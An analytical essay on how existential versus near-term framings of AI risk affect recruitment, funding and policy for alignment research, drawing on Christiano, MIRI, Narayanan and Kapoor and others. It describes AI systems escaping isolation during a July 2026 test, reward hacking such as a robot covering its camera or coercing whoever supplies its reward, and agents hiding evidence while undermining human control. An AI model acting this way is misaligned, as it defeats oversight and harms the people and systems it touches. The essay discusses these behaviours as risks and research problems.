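# How existential and near-term framings of AI risk affect recruitment, funding and policy for alignment research

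## The two framings and the people they address

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its advocates need researchers to do the work, donors to fund it and governments to act on it, but they disagree about which risks to present first. Some start with the risk that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, while others start with the faults of systems already in use, which produce false information, mislead users and sometimes treat job applicants unfairly.

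The *existential framing* presents AI safety work mainly as a way to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The *near-term framing* presents the same work mainly as a way to make current systems reliable and reduce harms that people already see. An advocate may believe both and still choose one to present first.

### One project, two pitches

Suppose a team wants to detect when a language model deceives its users. The researchers record the model's internal activity while it answers honestly and while it misleads, train a second program to tell the recordings apart, and test that program on new conversations. Here are two invented pitches for the work.

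> *Existential:* AI systems will soon outthink the people who supervise them. A system that can hide its aims could take control for good, and most of us could die. We are building a way to catch one lying while humans can still switch it off.

> *Near-term:* Millions of people ask AI models about their health, their money and their legal rights, and the models sometimes mislead them. We are building a test that catches this, so that companies can fix a model before they sell it.

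An applicant could use either framing for the same grant application, but the reader would have to accept different claims. The existential framing depends on a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet. A sceptic can check the near-term framing now by using a chatbot, but it gives them little reason to prefer the project to other work on product quality.

### Three contrasts in one label

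"Existential versus near-term" mixes three contrasts: how severe the harm is, how soon it comes, and how well documented it is. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) traces the confusion through published definitions, including one that defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology is. The paper separates four dimensions: the AI system's capabilities and the timing, certainty and extremity of its impacts. The first two both concern time, which leaves the three contrasts above, each a matter of degree.

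Severity is the clearest example. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events in which people lose control of an AI system by how many people they affect and how badly, and by how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Extinction is at the extreme of both scales, with many less severe harms below it. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert put the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but thought AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, well worth debating. He also complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. The term usually covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, while "catastrophic risk" covers very large harms that may fall short of that.

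How soon a harm arrives and how severe it is are separate questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices perpetuated by today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, which would make them a long-term impact of a present technology. A severe danger can also deserve work before it is close. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superhuman AI posed no existential threat because experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Etzioni was attacking, had never assumed that superhuman AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange as a disagreement about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at that time.

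The difference that divides people most may be how well each kind of harm is documented. Researchers can count the errors of a deployed system, but nobody has observed an irreversible loss of control, and a record of one would come too late to use. People also differ in their values. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe one stereotyped camp as seeking to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other as attending first to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. They think the root difference may simply be how likely each camp thinks uncontrollable AI is. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the best definition of the field sets no sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms.

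### How the contrast in time weakened

The essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023) still placed the existential worry among "far-future risks that sound like science fiction." Paul Christiano's public estimates show that this description is dated. Christiano once led language-model alignment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents in machine-learning systems. Fortune (2023) quoted him as seeing "maybe a 10 to 20% chance" of an AI takeover that kills many or most humans. He placed the worst odds, about even, in the period shortly after AI reaches human level, but in the quoted remarks he gave no date for when that would happen.

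On 9 September 2026, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and added that these numbers were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

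Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research, which OpenAI has predicted it might be capable of within 18 months. His own guess ranges from several months to several years. Each improvement in AI would then supply more and better automated researchers to find the next one. If bottlenecks don't hold back this loop, he thinks six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, and an agent that pursues reward may have reason to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Unless alignment improves, Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of the superintelligence that follows, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and he wrote that "most people could die" as a result.

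The 15% he gave in 2026 falls inside his 2023 range, but it now applies to three named years. The comparison is loose, because a takeover that kills most people is not quite the same as an irreversible loss of control, and the figures have kept changing. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November he thought the one-year risk of a takeover was nearer 10% than 1%. Other researchers reject the timetable. Lambert argues that the case for runaway self-improvement understates the human bottlenecks in building models, and expects AI to become superhuman in some kinds of work while staying weak in others.

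Recent incidents have also blurred the line between documented and speculative harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes two interpretations of this and similar break-ins. Two researchers from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, saw them as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits saw them as security incidents and considered better security practice the more attainable place to start. Anthropic has described its own cases in both ways. In July it called three of them operational failures more than alignment failures, and in September, after finding a fourth, it stressed the models' reasoning and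 recklessness. The break-ins are good evidence that models can get around the controls meant to contain them, but much weaker evidence that people would fail to regain control afterwards.

### The audiences

An advocate may address machine-learning researchers, students, philanthropists, governments or voters. These groups control different things and have different ways to check what they hear.

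Machine-learning researchers can do alignment research themselves, and many want to know whether there is any useful work to do. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher in the field, once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that anyone could work on the problem productively. A feasible experiment might have answered that doubt, but a grimmer account of the danger would not have.

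Students have not yet settled on a specialism, so a message can change their whole career. But training takes years, and a student who believes humans may lose control of AI within three years has reason to hurry and also to think a doctorate pointless.

Philanthropists often compare causes by scale. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2016 that it was more interested, all else equal, in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply." Extinction is the extreme case by that measure, so a donor who reasons this way has little reason to start with product faults.

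Governments need wording that officials can turn into rules and defend after a change of minister. Reliability is easier to put in a document's title than extinction, and the document can still address the graver concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, has a subtitle about a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" and a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

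Voters seldom have time to test technical claims, and they influence research only through the politicians they elect. Lambert calls fear the simplest story, the one people cannot look away from. Fear may hold voters' attention but still leave them with no idea what to ask their representatives for.

All of this is inferred from each group's situation, and evidence may overturn it. Advocates cannot keep these audiences separate, because a warning that a researcher posts for colleagues can reach ministers and voters the same evening, in the same words.

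### Which framing led, and when

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, brought the existential framing to a wide audience. He argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals.

Six months later, people with the same worry were using much milder words. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then issued an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter recommended research on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers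 among the early signatories. Among them were Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of extinction. The number of signatories later passed 11,000. Within days of the letter's release, Elon Musk promised $10 million for grants to fund the research it called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and the institute administered the money.

The mild wording let people who did not share the deeper worry sign. Etzioni signed, and a year later published his case against the extinction threat. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed.

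The existential framing regained prominence in 2023. In March the institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but Bristow and colleagues recount that it also drew sharp criticism from researchers who thought it neglected harms the industry was already causing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The organisers explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind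 and Anthropic signed, but leaders of Meta did not. The press release also called it crucial to address harms that people already felt, and in October the institute joined the group Encode Justice in a letter on "present harms and emerging threats".

Political attention then moved away from both existential and near-term risks. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025–2026 "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions." He thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023.

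Attention swung back to extinction in September 2026, when the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, set off a public argument about it. Lambert observed that many people had tried to start the same argument for years without success, and that rising stakes had since made the public more receptive. Critics attacked the framing itself. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that blindly believing talk of death would hide real risks such as economic or social destabilisation. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that replies to the warnings should address their framing rather than probabilities, because the AI industry had set the terms of the debate.

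### Framing effects, and what to measure

A framing effect occurs when different ways of presenting the same matter lead people to judge it differently. In the strict case, the two versions are logically equivalent, as when a surgeon says either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. The pitches for the deception detector differ more, since they stress different reasons and make different claims. A listener who responds to only one of them may be reacting to its wording or may have learned something from it.

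A message test can help isolate the effect of wording, because researchers assign people to messages at random and keep the project, the speaker and the request constant. Comparing the signatures on the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement cannot isolate that effect, because the two also differed in what they asked for and in how capable AI was when they appeared. In either case, how persuasive a message is does not show whether it is true.

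The outcome researchers count as success matters just as much. It may be stated concern (what people say they believe or fear), stated intention (what they say they would do) or action (what they go on to do).

| Outcome | Stated concern | Stated intention | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers recruited | Rates loss of control as a serious risk | Would apply for a safety fellowship | Takes the post and does the research |
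| Money raised | Agrees that the cause deserves funds | Pledges a gift | Pays a grant |
| Policy adopted | A voter worries; a minister gives a speech | A party promises a bill | A legislature passes a law or funds an institute |

The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll measured concern, not how many of them would change their vote over the issue. Musk acted by giving $10 million. Adding a signature is also an action, but it takes little effort.

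Actions also need interpreting. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI misalignment would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, thought that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermined the warning. Christiano had said he joined the board because of the danger, which he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce. An observer who knew only that he had joined could not tell which interpretation was right.

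### Three positions

Some advocates would start with the danger of extinction. They consider it the real reason for the work and think no smaller danger justifies career changes or new laws on the scale they want. Others would start with reliability and present harms, which listeners can check for themselves. They fear that talk of extinction costs the field credibility or draws help away from people AI already hurts. A third group would combine the two, either by presenting extinction risk as an extension of failures already visible or by telling each audience about the risks that concern it.

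Much of the disagreement between advocates of the two framings can be tested against evidence. They disagree about whether research into today's failures also reduces existential risk, and about which message attracts capable researchers and which drives them away. They also disagree about drift, the movement of recruits or money away from the problem that first motivated the recruiters or funders. Other disputes are whether fear leads the public to act or only to worry, and whether governments respond to warnings of extinction or wait for harms they can document.

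## The case for stating the danger of extinction first

The most uncompromising advocates of this view work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the podcaster Jim Rutt called them "stone serious" about the "Everyone Dies" part. Soares compares AI development to an aeroplane with no landing gear, whose engineers admit the fault, promise to build the gear in flight, give themselves an 80% chance of success and invite everyone aboard. In *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (The Great Simplification, 2025), he adds that even the field's optimists put the chance that AI "kills us all" at about 10%.

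Others who are much less sure of disaster also favour this opening. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda each advised effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, to introduce their movement through the risk of extinction. Together, they and MIRI make five arguments for this approach.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
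| Candour earns trust | Listeners notice when a speaker holds something back, and they trust speakers who don't. | People who fear extinction should say so. |
| Hedging hides belief | Listeners judge a danger by the speaker's manner and demands. Someone who feared for everyone's life would not sound embarrassed or ask for little. | A mild message tells listeners that the danger is mild. |
| Recruits follow the reason they accepted | Researchers have much freedom to choose problems, and they choose by the goal that drew them in. | Recruits who accept the extinction argument will work on problems that bear on it. |
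| Costly policy needs a danger to match | Halting advanced AI would cost a great deal. Governments accept such costs only to avoid something worse. | Only a warning of extinction can win a halt. |
| People alive today have enough at stake | AI could kill them within decades, and nearly everyone already cares about that. | The case needs no special ethics of the far future. |

### Candour and hedging

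MIRI (2024) set out its communications strategy after colleagues had advised it to be more diplomatic. It replied that many organisations already offered a watered-down message, though many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. It also argued that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. It accepted that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it for a while. A member of its staff wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that credibility matters more than respectability, which may be overrated.

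In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that speakers who seem ashamed of their fear teach listeners to find it shameful. He recalls a dinner where he urged the guests to be frank with an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years.

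His best evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. Of about seven national security professionals whom the authors approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one pleaded lack of time. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it in public. Blunt words did not repel everyone in Washington, but the AI workers' refusal to comment matters more for recruitment.

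The reach of resignation posts is weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic got more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's 2024 post, in which he complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, got 6.1 million. But when Mrinank Sharma warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril", his post got only about 1 million. Bluntness alone cannot explain the differences in reach, and Fortune pointed to a more receptive political climate.

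Soares's main example of hedging is SB 1047, a California bill that in his telling more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name extinction openly and ask for stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares noted that politicians such as JD Vance talked about regulation as a way to protect established companies, and inferred that they had never understood the bill as a response to a mortal threat. He thought it looked "fishy" for people who expected everyone to die to ask for annual reports. He also conceded that the episode fitted both his view and the drafter's, and his friend later pointed out that speaking openly could work in 2025 without having worked in 2023.

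Critics of Anthropic's Dario Amodei have since reacted much as Soares would predict. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI models could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, doubted him because his remedies were "relatively toothless". Hashim, in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, thought his timid proposals made the warnings easy to dismiss as hype. Both thought his proposals were too mild for so severe a warning. A speaker could fix that mismatch by proposing stronger measures or by giving a milder warning, so these reactions support matching proposals to warnings more than they support talking about extinction.

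### What recruits do next

In a comment on Alexander (2022), *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the philosopher William MacAskill advised advocates to promote their goals rather than the means to them, because the best means can change. People who give up meat for their health may swap beef for chicken, which doesn't help an advocate who is concerned about animals. By the same reasoning, a researcher who joined to make chatbots reliable may leave once chatbots seem reliable, even if more capable systems have learned to hide their faults.

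MacAskill used the principle to argue against opening with extinction. His goal was to protect future generations, and appealing to people's fear of dying soon was only a means to that. He warned that if AI progress slowed, recruits who had joined out of fear might leave to work on anything at all, and the people who had frightened them would lose their reputation. Others might decide that AI mattered enormously, judge the risk small compared with the benefits, and try to speed up AI development.

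That last worry has some historical support. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) recounts that fear of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. People who accepted the danger concluded that conscientious developers had to build the technology before worse ones did. Stating the danger openly can therefore draw people into AI development as well as alignment research. Advocates who want only the research have to explain why building faster is the wrong response.

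### Costly policy

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. It expects ordinary political bargaining to weaken any lesser bill into an ineffective compromise. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

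That phrase contains two claims. The "only if" is plausible, because no government would stop a leading industry over faulty chatbots. The "if" is much less secure, because a politician can believe the warning and still refuse to halt. Soares's own essay includes an example that counts against it. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, when an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Unlike a traveller who declines to board Soares's aeroplane, a country that stops building AI remains exposed to what others build.

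Seeking a halt is also different from seeking more alignment research. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment work. Its argument about costly policies is little help to an advocate who wants a modest research budget, because a government might well approve one for a less serious reason than the danger of extinction.

### A danger to people alive now

Many effective altruists used to introduce AI risk through longtermism, the view that we should do much more to protect future generations, including people who might live thousands of years from now. Alexander thought this was unnecessary. He cited a 2020 forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and proposed telling people under about fifty that AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

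Alexander used an example to show where the two outlooks differ. Suppose a donor can either rescue 1 billion people from poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth, and suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. The first option is worth 1 billion × 0.1, or 100 million lives. The second is worth 10 billion × 0.01, also 100 million. A donor who counts only living people is indifferent, while one who also counts all future generations strongly favours preventing the war. But Alexander thought such choices almost never arise in practice. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 7,000 lives on average. Good global health charities could save that many for roughly $30 million, and he expected the same sum to cut the risk by far more than one in a million.

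Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, reduced the pitch to two claims: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction within his lifetime, and engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1% chance. He argued that every further claim risks losing the listener. He wrote as someone who prioritises people alive today and doesn't identify as a longtermist. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

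The argument relies on a disputed forecast instead of a disputed moral premise. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could still be persuaded by longtermism, but has much less reason to be persuaded by Nanda's argument. Nanda called his own claims "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical. He also admitted that his pitch might attract people who learn to worry about AI but not how to compare causes, and who would then fail to notice if a greater problem appeared.

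### When a secondary reason misleads

An advocate can present a deception detector as a consumer safeguard without saying anything false. This becomes a problem when listeners would decide differently if they knew the advocate's main reason. A company that buys the detector to catch bad medical advice gets what it paid for, whatever its makers fear. But a student who joins the team to improve products has a fair complaint on discovering that the team will drop any project unrelated to AI takeover. So does a legislator who votes for a reporting rule without knowing that its drafters see it as the first step towards a halt to AI development.

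An advocate who would want the detector even if extinction were impossible has two honest reasons for it and may give either first, provided they don't conceal the other when asked. But if they would lose interest in the detector once extinction was ruled out, they are offering a reason they don't act on themselves.

Readers may lose trust in an argument when they later discover where it came from, as happened to Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo. In his article there, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* (October 2026), he describes reading a report on AI risk from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the US government. He found sensible its proposals that developers should show new systems are safe before release and that public institutions should share in the decisions. Then he checked the footnotes, which led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, Yudkowsky,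 MacAskill and institutes around them. He distrusts their values and reasoning, and his confidence in the report collapsed, though he still thought the risks might be real. RAND had hidden nothing, so an advocate who conceals a motive could expect a worse reaction. But if Marshall had known the sources at the start, he might never have reached the proposals he liked.

The argument from honesty applies only to people who already consider extinction the main reason for their work, and it requires them to say how likely they think extinction is. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to discuss, so he would mislead people by leading with it. Nanda put the risk at 10–20%, so he could not honestly present the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as his own view.

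### The science-fiction objection

The technology writer Cal Newport calls superintelligence a "fairy tale" and wants laboratories to focus on useful products. Ball argues that the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Soares advises speakers to answer such dismissals by asking what the listener knows that Nobel laureates and the heads of laboratories don't. This reply works poorly on Ball, who complains that journalists already defer to the people building the technology. A danger's resemblance to fiction isn't evidence against it, but speakers still need to explain how the danger would arise, and citing eminent people doesn't do that.

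In a Jacobin essay, Richard Seymour disputes the explanation itself, writing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat has. He argues that researchers call its regular behaviour a "goal" for convenience, then treat that goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. Defenders can reply that the danger depends on what a system does. The break-out by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was useful for their task, whether or not they wanted anything. But the extinction argument also assumes that a model can hold a hidden aim for months, which the incident does not show.

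### Fatalism

Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. A psychology professor who commented on Alexander's essay feared that people who already accept the danger could burn out or become unable to act, and recommended countering this with hopeful pictures of the future.

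MIRI's answer is to give people something to do. It asks governments to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to. Nanda's answer is more personal. He finds the subject heavy and draws his motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the company of colleagues, so fear may bring people into the field without being what keeps them working there.

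A call for a halt gives voters something to demand, but it doesn't give machine-learning students experiments to run and may even draw people out of research. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the idea that safety-minded companies and employees should simply stop work and raise awareness. He agrees that public awareness could help win a global pause. But if the pause never comes, he thinks survival may depend on the alignment teams inside leading companies, which resignations would weaken.

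### Marketing and regulatory capture

Many critics see extinction warnings as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that a machine able to end civilisation must also be able to handle office email. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. Critics also allege regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House adviser David Sacks accused a "doomer industrial complex" of using fear to do this, and Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

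Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried, and cites a survey of mostly academic researchers. Some insiders have also risked their own money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Company leaders also held these fears before they had AI products to sell. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he was debating the danger with Yudkowsky. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 statement in which Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

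Alexander also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". There are signs that the warnings hurt business, and Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during September's alarm. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* takes the companies at their word and reaches the conclusion in its title, which would be a bad result for a marketing campaign.

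This is a good answer to the charge of conspiracy, but the more careful critics do not allege one. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", Seymour accepts that they are made in good faith, and Lennard sets the executives' beliefs aside. Marshall raises a different problem in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, which is that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both AI developers and the people sounding the alarm. Warnings from inside and outside the companies may therefore be less independent than they look, although the results of a broad survey of conference authors are harder to explain by this overlap.

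Amodei has responded to the capture charge by saying that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, that people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views oversimplify (Fortune, 2026). The dispute is easier to settle by examining a particular rule than by judging a speaker's motives. Whether the warnings behind it were sincere or began as advertising, a licence that only the largest companies can afford would protect those companies, while a duty that falls only on the largest developers would burden them.

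## The case for leading with reliability and present harms

Two advocates can make the same pitch about unreliable chatbots for different reasons. Their near-term framing is *instrumental* if they expect AI to threaten human survival but think a milder opening wins more help. It is *sincere* if they care about present harms for their own sake and think the threat to survival is small, or too poorly defined to plan around. The difference matters once chatbots improve, because that satisfies the sincere advocate but leaves the instrumental advocate's main problem unsolved.

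### Recasting the danger as laboratory problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, showed how to present long-run worries as ordinary research. They noted that public discussion of AI accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents. They thought accidents could be discussed without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision." They did not dismiss the larger danger, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, now warn of catastrophe.

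The paper sets out five problems, which the authors illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its camera so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone, because it can't ask people about every object |
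| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

A cleaning robot can illustrate reward hacking. Its designer wants a clean office, but the robot has only an imperfect view of the office through its sensors, so the designer rewards it when its camera shows no mess. The robot can then earn the reward by covering its camera instead of cleaning. If the designer rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, it can earn more by making messes. The designer may also notice that robots that clean well use a lot of bleach, but if bleach use is rewarded, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Each measure is correlated with cleanliness only until the robot starts to maximise it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

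Amodei and colleagues discussed possible remedies and their weaknesses. Capping the reward discourages some extreme strategies but doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. A designer can plant a loophole as a trip wire and stop any agent that uses it, though a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere. They suggested testing training methods in simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perceptions, to find methods that keep it working on the real task.

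The same problem leads back to the long-run worry, because an agent that can act widely enough could tamper with whatever computes its reward. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. A student can study a small version of this without having an opinion about superintelligence, which partly answers Andrew Ng's doubt that anyone could work on the problem productively. It remains unclear whether a remedy that works on a simple agent would work on one that can recognise a test.

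### What machine-learning researchers reward

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave a newer list of problems for the age of large models. It argued that safety should be a leading priority because people were using machine learning in more and more high-stakes settings. *Pragmatic AI Safety* (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022), a series of essays for effective altruists, gave another reason for the paper's wording, which was that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk." The series then went through many of the same problems and explained how each bore on that risk.

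One of those problems was honest AI, which covers work like the deception detector. They thought "faithful outputs" would readily appeal to machine-learning researchers. They described the same work to effective altruists as a way to expose an AI system that hides its plans until people can no longer stop it.

Hendrycks and Woodside based their advice on a theory of how machine learning advances and what motivates its researchers. In their view, the field advances when someone turns a vague goal into a metric for comparing methods, and researchers then have to convince anonymous reviewers that they have made progress. Many of the best researchers choose problems because they find them interesting, and money has limited influence on them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, was working entirely in academia, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had kept university posts, although industry would have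 paid for more of their time. Warnings also have limited influence, especially when they come from people who have contributed little to the field. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore recommended funding interesting, well-defined tasks and keeping contributions high relative to complaints. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* similarly advises anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield to define its metrics.

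This is informed opinion from people inside the profession, who did not test it by showing researchers different messages. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 extinction statement, so eminent researchers can accept the blunter message, although AI had become much more capable by then.

It is debatable whether leaving the existential case out of the 2021 paper was honest. Robustness and monitoring are useful whether or not AI threatens extinction, and Hendrycks openly published his existential reason for the work within about a year. But academics who read only the paper could not take that reason into account.

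### Bowman's appeal to language researchers

Samuel Bowman, who studies language models at New York University, moved from one framing towards the other within a year. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) criticised colleagues who reacted to hype by playing down what language systems could do. He argued that false claims about the systems' limits damaged the credibility the field needed to deal with present harms, such as biased screening of job applicants. He added only afterwards that such claims also left the field unprepared for the much larger effects of future systems. He told AI safety readers that he had written the paper to introduce language researchers to the risks, because most of those he met at conferences didn't know the arguments.

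His 2022 appeal, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, was more direct. He called the risk "potentially catastrophic" in the opening paragraph, then argued for it from evidence his colleagues in natural language processing (NLP) could check. Models had reached human level on most of the tests that researchers considered credible in 2018 or 2019, and some useful abilities had appeared without anyone designing them. Almost every harm that language technology already caused could therefore grow. For example, a government might be able to afford the equivalent of one censor for every citizen.

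Bowman then turned to loss of control. He argued that people would set up AI systems to pursue long-range goals because such systems would be valuable. A system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has reason to acquire power and prevent people from switching it off, and nobody understands modern models well enough to rule this out. Bowman expected readers to ask whether he was really talking about effective altruism, and answered "a little, but not really."

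He was also announcing a new alignment group of about a dozen researchers at the university. They had signed on from the start, so we can't use their number to judge how many people the appeal persuaded.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a sincere case for near-term priorities in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

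"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research may settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, a 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to change that.

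Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk because organisations test a machine on minor tasks before trusting it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it that trust. A deceptive system might pass these early trials, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and protect the systems the model might attack.

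That answer assumes that somebody does the engineering, so it also supports funding the deception detector. The trust argument is weaker for harm that begins in the laboratory, where gradual adoption offers little protection. OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment in July 2026 during a test, not in a job that anyone had trusted them to do.

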